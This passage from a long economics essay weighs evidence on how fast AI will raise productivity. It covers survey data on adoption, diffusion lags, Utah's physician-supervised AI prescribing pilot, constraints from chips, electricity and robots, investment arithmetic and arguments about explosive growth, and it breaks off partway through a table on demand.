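Frey thinks the 2025 figures are mostly due to the business cycle. When demand is strong, companies run their machines for longer and their staff work harder, so output per hour rises even if technology has not improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates this effect and removes it. Frey reports that productivity grew by only 0.2 percent on the bank's adjusted measure in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. The ordinary measure grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in that quarter.

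Part of the gap between Frey and Brynjolfsson comes from what they measure. Frey describes the 0.2 percent as labour productivity, but the page he links to contains the bank's estimates of TFP, which excludes gains from added capital. The bank's adjustment for how hard people are working is also an estimate, because nobody can observe that directly. Frey's number is a good reason to doubt that technology surged in 2025, but it is much weaker support for his prediction that AI will do less for productivity than the computer did, because one poor year is little evidence of what will happen over the next ten.

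Syverson's essay points to a timing problem in Brynjolfsson's argument. Syverson finds that productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Investment in AI was still small relative to the economy when this acceleration began. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the country came out of the pandemic, which could have raised productivity without AI. Syverson concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause but could be contributing by now, as both investment and business use have grown quickly. If AI's contribution had become large, though, productivity growth should have increased further as AI spread, but the latest annual figure of 2.4 percent is hardly above the average since 2022.

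AI may be raising productivity even if the growth rate stays steady. Baily and colleagues point out that machine learning and other information technology already contribute to the trend, and that their effect may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to make up for that decline before growth could rise. Companies' unmeasured spending on retraining and reorganisation may also hide some of the early gains, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve. Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity eventually, because generative AI has many uses, leads to further inventions and helps researchers, but they think its size and timing are very uncertain.

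However, fading contributions from older technology could hide only a modest effect. At its peak, information technology as a whole added about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, far less than the gap of almost 10 points between the latest annual figure and the first year of the three-year example.

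## Estimating how quickly organisations will adopt the technology

One explanation for the weak national figures is that most organisations have barely started using AI. Economists call the spread of a technology from first use to ordinary use "diffusion", and it took decades for electricity, tractors and computers. If slow diffusion is the reason, the forecast could be right about the tools and just too early.

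### Access, regular use and reorganised work

A company can pay for an AI system that few of its staff use, and even if they use it every day, the company may not change how it works. Surveys measure different stages of this process, so one can find that a quarter of businesses use AI while another finds that three-quarters of workers have an employer that does.

The lower figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent of establishments had used AI in the latest survey, and 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

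The Census figure counts a café the same as a bank. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, points out that 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but together employ only 27 percent of workers. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. When the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives in November 2025 and weighted their answers by employment, it found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, compared with a Census figure of 18 percent at the end of that year. Allen treats the 78 percent as an upper bound on access, which seems right, because an executive may count a tool that only one department has. A smaller share of employees, 49 percent, said in August 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of polling results.

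Payment records show higher access to AI than the Census does. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in records from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers are probably younger and more technical than the average firm.

Regular use is less common. In Gallup's August poll, 32 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, up from 23 percent a year earlier, and 16 percent used it daily, up from 10 percent (the older figures are from Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. It was between 8 and 17 percent in the other seven industries.

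Hours of use give a better idea of how deeply people use generative AI than the share of people who use it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2 percent of workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, but for only 6.3 percent of all working hours. The average user therefore used it for about one working hour in seven. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found lower use, averaging 1.5 hours a week.

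Few organisations have changed how they work. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 14 percent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Only about half of employees work in such organisations, so this is roughly 7 percent of all employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing and rarely in production or distribution. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate.

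The Census series needs careful reading because only about a tenth of businesses respond and the Bureau has changed its question twice. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that measured use jumped from about 10 to 18 percent in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking only about "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since October 2026 because of an executive order. The growth between those two changes is probably real. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in that period, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied.

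The survey behind the 6.3 percent figure also gives a rough idea of what wider use could achieve. It estimates that generative AI saves time equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 hours without it, so AI made output per hour about 1.35 times as high. If people used the same tools in the same way all day and saved time at the same rate, output per hour would rise by about 35 percent, well short of doubling. Wider use alone therefore can't produce the forecast growth, and most of the gain would have to come from better tools or reorganised work. The calculation relies on people's own estimates of the time they saved, and it is probably generous because people tend to use AI where it helps most.

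### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, finds that generative AI gained users among workers faster than the personal computer did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The Decoder reports that generative AI reached in two years the usage rates that computers and the internet took more than five years to reach. Technologies had already been spreading faster over time, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated that trend to 2022 to get a typical adoption time of about ten years. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10 percent of Americans, and about six months more to reach 30 percent.

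Comparing the adoption of AI with that of personal computers favours AI, because ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, whereas a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in 1981. The comparison also measures only first use, and the productivity gains from computers came much later. American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, some 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer. By that standard, four years after ChatGPT's launch is early to expect similar gains.

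Technologies have taken even longer to spread across countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies.

### How a delay differs from a slowdown

Suppose that the best firms in the fast half double their productivity every three years, and that ordinary firms follow the same path *L* years later. Relative to the best firms, ordinary firms then produce

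2^(−*L*/3)

as much per hour. With a lag of six years, that is a quarter. But ordinary firms also double their productivity every three years, because they are doing what the best firms did six years before. A constant lag lowers the level of productivity and leaves its growth rate at 26 percent a year.

The early years are the exception. If the best firms start improving in 2026, ordinary firms don't improve at all until 2032, so an observer in 2031 could easily conclude that the forecast had failed. A slowdown looks better at first because ordinary firms start improving immediately, although they take six years to double their productivity (last column of the table).

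| Years since the best firms began improving | Best firms | Ordinary firms, six years behind | Ordinary firms, doubling every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | No change | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 4 times | No change | 2 times |
| 12 | 16 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 256 times | 64 times | 16 times |

For twelve years the delayed firms are behind, and after that they pull away.

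If ordinary firms double their productivity every six years, their lag lengthens by half a year every year. More generally, if the lag lengthens by *x* years each year, their productivity doubles every 3/(1 − *x*) years. If it lengthens by a full year every year, their productivity does not grow. If the lag shrinks from six years to three over six years, their productivity doubles every two years, growing by 41 percent a year, faster than that of the best firms. Growth this fast would end when the lag stopped shrinking, so extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

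The lag has lengthened recently. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal for the OECD, compared firms across rich countries. It found that since 2001, output per hour in manufacturing had grown by about 3 percent a year at the world's most productive firms but only about half a percent at others. If the leading firms in the fast half doubled their productivity every three years and ordinary firms again grew at a sixth of that rate, ordinary firms would double theirs every 18 years, growing by about 4 percent a year.

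Faster productivity growth would give firms much stronger reasons to keep up. When the best firms improve by 2 percent a year, a firm 35 years behind them produces half as much per hour. At 26 percent a year, a firm only three years behind does. Few insurers could survive with twice their rivals' labour costs, so competition should make slow firms adopt sooner or drive them out of business. Competition has much less effect on public hospitals, schools and courts.

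Some organisations may never adopt AI. Suppose they account for a fifth of the work in the fast half and keep that share. If they make the same products as everyone else, average output per hour after ten years is 8.3 times its starting level instead of 10.1, and it grows by 25 percent in the tenth year. The non-adopters barely affect growth by then, because their output has become a tiny part of the total. Output grows much less if they make something customers can't get elsewhere, such as building permits. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output after ten years is 4.9 times its starting level even if workers can move freely, and it can never exceed 25 times that starting level.

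The reasoning above assumes that productivity doubles repeatedly. If AI doubles it only once, slow adoption does reduce annual growth, because it spreads a fixed gain over more years. Productivity in the affected half of the economy would grow by an average of 7.2 percent a year if firms took ten years to adopt AI, and by 2.3 percent if they took thirty.

### Reasons for delay

The electric motor is the classic case of a technology whose benefits came late because factories had to change to make good use of it. Paul David described this case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached half only in about 1920. In older factories, one steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a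 shaft. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They usually needed a new factory to do this, so it made sense to wait until the old one wore out. David linked the spread of these motors to about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

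An insurer that gives its analysts an AI tool for drafting reports, without changing how they work, is somewhat like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. AEI, a Washington think tank, makes a similar comparison with the Farmall tractor, and argues that companies first have to clean their data, redesign workflows and move workers to tasks where AI helps. Reorganising an office should take less time than rebuilding a factory, because companies don't have to wait for old buildings or machinery to wear out.

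Reorganising also distorts the statistics, which causes the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes, measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they return to production and the firm makes 130 units, the whole increase counts as productivity growth in the statistics, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson corrected for such investment in computers and software in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), and estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

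McElheran and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence of an early dip with AI. In surveys of American manufacturers run with the Census Bureau, factories became less productive soon after adopting industrial AI, while earlier adopters later grew faster. The J-curve is a real possibility, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing number. Anyone who relies on it should say when the measured gains will appear.

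Large companies also take time to buy things. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that before one of them adopts Anthropic's Claude Code, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, senior managers have to justify the cost to the people below them, and someone has to plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Start-ups adopt the same product many months sooner. A delay of months matters little beside a lag of six years, and it may not recur, because a customer who has signed a contract can often get the next model as an update. Giving the AI new permissions, such as permission to change customer records without asking anyone, would cause another delay.

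Trust within the organisation also seems to matter. Gallup finds that in organisations with AI, only 36 percent of employees strongly agree that their manager supports its use. Those who do are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. This is a correlation, and managers may encourage AI where it already works well.

The share of UK businesses using AI rose from 12 to 35 percent between 2023 and 2026, but the average adopter uses only 1.6 AI tools, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that only a third of businesses planning to use AI felt ready to introduce it. The most common reasons non-users gave for not using AI were that they lacked the skills and had not identified a need. Some businesses that see no need for AI may not know what it can do, but others may be right that it has little to offer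 them yet.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

American states generally allow only licensed clinicians to prescribe drugs, so even an AI that always chose the right treatment would need a clinician's signature. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

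Suppose that an ordinary acne consultation takes 15 minutes of a doctor's time, an approval takes 5 and a later review takes 3, and that the weekly sample covers one patient in ten. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stage | Doctor's time per patient | Patients per hour of doctor's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultation | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Patients 1 to 100 | 5 minutes | 12 |
| Patients 101 to 500 | 3 minutes | 20 |
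| After patient 500 | 18 seconds | 200 |

Most of the gain comes at the last stage, without any improvement in the AI. The time needed to reach that stage depends on demand. It is almost a year with 10 patients a week and five weeks with 100.

Safety evidence takes longer to collect for riskier drugs. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the state can be 95 percent confident only that the drug seriously harms fewer than about 3 percent of patients. After 500 patients without serious harm, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent, which may be enough for an acne cream. To rule out a death rate of one in 10,000 for a more dangerous drug, the state would need about 30,000 patients without a death, and a better AI would not reduce that number.

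Utah has already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, so its regulators can approve many drugs at once. If other states follow and keep approving drugs in large groups, licensing will cause a roughly constant lag. But if each new type of drug needs its own pilot in every state, the lag will lengthen as AI improves. Liability could take longer to settle than licensing, because courts decide who pays for a mistake only after someone has been harmed.

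### Does regulation keep technology out of health, education and housing?

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a broader claim about regulation in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023). He contrasts goods that technology has made cheaper, such as televisions and software, with health care, education and housing, which have kept getting more expensive. He argues that governments and established providers control those three sectors so tightly that innovation in them is practically forbidden, and that they will take up a growing share of the economy as their prices rise. This is a version of the Baumol effect in which regulation causes the slow productivity growth.

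The Census data don't support the claim that AI can't enter health care. By early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used it, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. However, a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients, and the rules Andreessen complains about apply mainly to diagnosis.

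Rising prices are weak evidence too, because the Baumol effect also raises the prices of lightly regulated services such as haircuts. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, concludes that the Baumol effect explains rising prices in health care and education better than regulation does.

Andreessen has a stronger case on housing. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that output per worker in construction was much lower in 2020 than in 1970. Other economists attribute part of the decline to land-use rules, which keep projects small and make each one different. Builders gain little from automation if they can't build the same house many times.

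Even if Andreessen is right about all three sectors, the forecast could still come true. Together they make up more than a third of American GDP, which leaves room for half the economy to improve quickly. But they would limit the total gain. If a third of the economy never improved, total output could reach at most 3 times its starting level with an elasticity near zero, or 9 times with an elasticity of 0.5.

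### The dispute over speed

Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which he said grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Revenue shows only that customers are paying, though, and some of them may be paying for experiments. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue will probably follow within a year or two of AI systems as capable as Nobel prize-winners, but allows that it could take five years. He limits how much computing power Anthropic buys because being wrong by a year could bankrupt it. If ordinary firms trailed the best firms by one to five years, their productivity would be between 79 and 31 percent of the best firms' productivity.

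In the same interview, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, although AI should be easier to take on. An AI can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy, and an employer can copy one that has already worked well. Patel had tried using AI to choose clips from his interview transcripts. It did a seven-out-of-ten job and did not improve with feedback over months as an employee would, so he still hired people.

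The history of the tractor gives Patel some support. American farmers took about fifty years to replace their horses, and in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that this slow pace made economic sense. Tractors kept improving, and farm labour was cheap enough at first that horses were still worth using. The estimate that today's use of AI raises output per hour by only 35 percent also fits Patel's view.

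His comparison with hiring works less well for regulated jobs. A new doctor already has a licence and can be held responsible for mistakes, and Utah's pilot shows that what an AI is allowed to do can change overnight without any change to the AI. Companies have also spent decades designing jobs, training and supervision around people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between better AI methods, useful products, and changes in how people and institutions work. They argue that this last kind of change has always been slow and will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They were unimpressed by the early adoption figures because, although 40 percent of American adults in one survey used generative AI, the survey implied that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5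 percent of working hours. The latest figure, 6.3 percent, is higher but still small.

Their argument relies heavily on technologies that could not help with their own adoption, such as the electric motor, which could not redesign a factory. AI can help by cleaning data, connecting old software to new and drafting the documents that a security review requires. Amodei agrees that AI can do such work, but adds that someone still has to tell it to. New companies can also avoid much of the delay by building their operations around AI from the start.

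New companies therefore offer a good way to test Patel's view. They have no old procedures to change, so if AI could already do most office work, start-ups with a few employees should be taking business from established accountants, insurers and advertising agencies. If start-ups with full access to the best models gain little from them, the models are more likely to be the problem than old procedures. A sudden rise in AI use after the release of a better model would also support Patel's view, provided the companies had not changed their rules and procedures.

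If Amodei is right, large companies will stay a year or two behind start-ups, and the share of employees who say AI has transformed their workplace will soon rise well above 7 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that share and the share of working hours spent using AI will rise slowly even as models improve quickly.

Daily use so far looks more like Amodei's prediction. Half of American employees will use AI every day by 2032 if daily use keeps rising by 6 percentage points a year, or by early 2029 if it keeps rising by 60 percent a year. Neither outcome would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people can use a tool every day without their employer reorganising anything. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over three years. If Amodei's timetable is right, that forecast should look far too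 low by 2029.

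## Checking for limits in physical inputs, investment and demand

Even if every organisation adopted AI as soon as it could, the fast half would still need chips, electricity, machines, investors and customers. Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for AI to bring growth of 10 percent or more within 10 to 15 years. The three-year example implies growth of about that size at first, so we can check it against the same assumptions. The table lists the assumptions on the left and applies them to the example on the right.

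| What must hold | What happens in the example if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Machines take over work quickly across the whole economy | The fast half stops doubling, or turns out to be much less than half |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | The fast half keeps improving, but its weight in GDP shrinks |
| Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Output per hour can still rise, but machines stand idle |
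| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value | Part of each year's investment replaces what attackers destroyed |
| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | Growth depends on adding more machines of roughly today's quality |

Moll and Imas go too far in requiring all five assumptions. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. The assumptions are also related, since AI that could take over work throughout the economy could probably do most research too. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore probably understate the chance that all five hold. If each had a 70 percent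 chance, for example, that method would give only 17 percent.

Automation may not need to cover the whole economy either. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent when AI does 30 percent of tasks. The forecast's pace is harder to defend, because machines would have to take over human tasks several times as fast as they have in the past. Research feedback might also come too late to help. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth can take many decades to arrive if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause it.

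Cyberattacks would have to be enormous to cancel growth of this kind. The White House put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of world output that year. An attack that wiped out 10 percent of GDP would undo about one year of growth at 12 percent. If attackers destroyed a tenth of output every year, GDP would be lower but could still grow nearly as fast. Growth would slow much more if the losses kept rising as a share of output, or if firms disconnected their systems out of fear. Past losses are a poor guide to the worst case because AI is making attacks cheaper. However, defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first.

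The assumption about spending already fails to some extent if the elasticity of substitution is below one. Moll and Imas give further reasons why spending might move away from automated goods. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, and some services, such as live music, are worth more to buyers because a person provides them. These jobs and services could belong to the slow half, where they would hold back GDP without refuting the forecast for the fast half. Moll and Imas also mention scarce physical inputs, which are a bigger threat to the forecast because they could hold back the fast half.

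### Memory chips, electricity and construction

Memory chips are already scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the two main types of memory. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first, with no relief until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*). Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

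Phone buyers are paying for part of this. IDC forecasts that the average smartphone will cost 50 percent more in 2027 than in 2025, and that shipments will fall by a quarter, to 953 million. The average rises partly because manufacturers are abandoning cheap models. They shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Total spending on phones would still rise by about 12 percent, much as spending on oil rose when it became scarce in the 1970s.

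When AI used only a small share of the world's memory chips, AI companies could grow by diverting chips from phones and PCs. AI now uses half, so diverting the rest would allow at most one more doubling. After that, AI companies will need models that use less memory for the same work, or new chip factories, which take two years or more to build and equip.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) found that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site. In 2024 Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 AI chips in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days, using gas turbines for power.

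China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. It added more than 400 gigawatts (GW) in 2024, compared with average US power use of about 470 GW. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less than their rated output over a year. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the American delay comes from how projects are planned and approved, which the United States could change.

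### How much computing cognitive work would need

To estimate roughly how much these shortages matter, suppose AI does half of American cognitive work. The United States has about 160 million workers. If half of their work can be done on a computer, as Jones and Tonetti assume, AI would have to do the work of 40 million people.

Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about that many at its peak and perhaps a third as many in practice, so an AI worker needs three of them. With cooling and other equipment, three chips draw about 4.2 kilowatts. But the AI can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which makes it equal to 4.2 people. That comes to 1 kilowatt per person replaced:

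40 million people × 1 kilowatt = 40 GW

This would take about 29 million chips and 8 to 9 percent of American electricity. That is twice as much electricity as all American data centres used in 2023, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Carlsmith's methods mostly gave estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, which would require between 0.4 GW and 4,000 GW. An AI also does not have to work the way a brain does. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also treats the computing needed to replace workers as highly uncertain, and notes that a rush to buy chips could push up their price.

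In the three-year example, suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that the fast half's gains come entirely from AI doing work that people used to do. AI would do the work of 66 million people after three years and about 350 million after ten, because the fast half would be producing much more. Suppose also that the AI work done per unit of electricity doubles every two years. Tadepalli estimates that software alone has been improving faster than that. The power needed would peak at about 23 GW after three or four years and fall to 11 GW by the tenth.

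If these assumptions are roughly right, a shortage of computing could hold back the fast half in the next few years, while memory is short and new power lines are unfinished, but the shortage probably wouldn't last a decade. The AI workers would also compete with research for chips. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought work on Gemini would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much computing.

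### What robots can do now

Few industries consist entirely of cognitive work. If a fifth of an industry's hours are physical and robots can't do them, its output per hour can rise at most fivefold. At the forecast's pace, it would reach that limit in seven years.

Robots have improved a great deal. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November 2026, along with a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose AI models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

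A success rate does not reveal how much human time a robot saves. Suppose a person packs a part in 20 seconds, a robot takes a minute, and a person needs three minutes to sort out each failure. (These times are invented, and the 61 percent is there only for comparison.)

| Who packs, and how often the robot succeeds | Human minutes per 100 parts | Output per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 33 | 1 |
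| Robot, 61% | 117 | 0.3 times |
| Robot, 96% | 12 | 2.8 times |
| Robot, 99% | 3 | 11 times |

The first robot takes more time than it saves. Raising the success rate from 96 to 99 percent quadruples output per human hour, so reporting only the 96 percent from a trial leaves out how close the robot is to a much larger gain and how long its failures take to fix.

The cost of having a robot do an hour of human work depends on the robot's price, speed, lifetime and running hours. A $100,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $17 an hour if it runs 2,000 hours a year and $6 if it runs 6,000, before electricity and repairs. If it works at a third of a person's speed, it takes three hours to do an hour of human work, so the costs to compare with a worker's hourly wage are about $50 and $17.

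Manufacturers would then have to build 80 million humanoids to do the physical half of American work, if each did one person's job. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, mostly arms fixed in one place. Building the humanoids at that rate would take almost 150 years, or about seven if production doubled every year.

### How much the economy would have to invest

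Doubling the production of anything usually requires more factories and equipment. A technical note by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives the growth rate of an economy in which machines make more machines. In slightly different notation, it is

*g* = *i* × *q* − *d*

where *i* is the share of output invested, *q* is the yearly output from a dollar of capital and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. The same arithmetic applies to any economy in which capital and output grow at the same rate. The United States has roughly $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output. If 5 percent of it wears out each year, growing by 2 percent a year takes 21 percent of output, which is close to what the country actually invests.

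| Capital per $1 of yearly output | Share invested for 2% growth | For 12% growth | For 26% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 21% | 51% | 93% |
| $2 | 14% | 34% | 62% |
| $1 | 7% | 17% | 31% |

If each dollar of annual output still requires $3 of capital, as it does today, growth of 12 percent would require investing half of everything the country produces. China invested slightly less than that share at the height of its building boom. The best counterargument is that AI may let firms produce more with the capital they have. For example, an insurer that settles twice as many claims does not need a second office. If the half of the economy with fast productivity growth also makes machines, they will get cheaper, and the same spending will buy more of them.

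So far the investment boom has had little effect on GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect is about 0.6 percent. Both estimates exclude productivity gains, which Furman thinks have begun but are small and debatable. He also points out that the economy was already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's standards, so extra demand pushes up interest rates and holds back house building. Data centres are therefore already competing with other investment.

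Investors expect more. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from AI spending that the technology could add 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or 1.2 to 12 percent a year over four years. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the $1 trillion that big technology companies are investing in AI. These figures measure the gains needed to justify the investment, and investors may be wrong to expect them. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money, although the railways were useful.

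### Could automated industry expand itself?

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think growth could be much faster than any of this suggests. MacAskill has taken the other side of Moll's wager, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people do, total research effort should rise sharply. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

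They expect industry to then grow explosively. Today a new factory needs people to run it, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots could do the physical work, factories could make the robots that build and run the next factories, and the workforce would grow as fast as the machines.

Such an economy would be nearer the bottom row of the investment table. A machine that runs 160 hours a week instead of 80 produces twice as much per dollar of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow with today's production methods, and assumes that robots could keep factories running most of the time. Machines would still have to cool down, and worn cutting tools would still need replacing. If machines wore out with use rather than age, the post's theoretical maximum growth rate would be about 9 percentage points lower.

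Construction time would also slow growth. Suppose an economy needs only $1 of capital for each $1 of yearly output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and invests half of what it produces. It grows by 45 percent a year if each year's investment is in use by the next year. If every factory takes two more years to come into use, it grows by 26 percent a year. That matches the forecast's rate, but this economy invests more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States does.

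Fast industrial expansion would not make GDP grow equally fast. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of American GDP. If its output doubled in a year, GDP would rise by roughly 7 to 10 percent, depending on how prices changed. Later doublings would add less if people spent a smaller share of their money on manufactured goods. After ten doublings, a country would manufacture about a thousand times as much, but its people might be far less than a thousand times as rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore be right about industry while Moll wins the bet about GDP.

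A shortage of natural resources could stop the expansion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times today's GDP with current methods. At 30 percent annual growth, GDP would reach that level within 13 years. One reader of the LessWrong post calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The post's author accepts that current methods could not support an economy ten times as large, but says there are plenty of substitutes. That is probably true of many materials, though developing substitutes takes time and new equipment.

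Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Explosive growth could still be unlikely. The formula shows which numbers would have to change for MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast to come true, and today's economy is far from the required values.

### Who buys the output if wages fall?

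In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how automation could shrink the economy. People on an island eat fish and coconuts. When nets make fishing more productive, workers move to the coconut groves, still earn wages and can afford more of both foods. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers lose their income. The ten machine owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 units in total. The machines could produce 10,000, but most stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build more.

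Output per hour on this island is very high, but total output has fallen. A forecast about productivity could therefore come true in an economy that was getting poorer. But the example assumes that the owners run out of things to want and that the government does nothing.

As a less extreme example, suppose an economy's output doubles from 100 to 200, workers spend all of their income, and owners spend half of theirs. Whatever households don't buy has to go to investment, or firms will not sell everything they can make.

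| Case | Household spending | Left for investment |
|---|---|---|
| Before: output 100, wages 60 | 80 | 20 (20% of output) |
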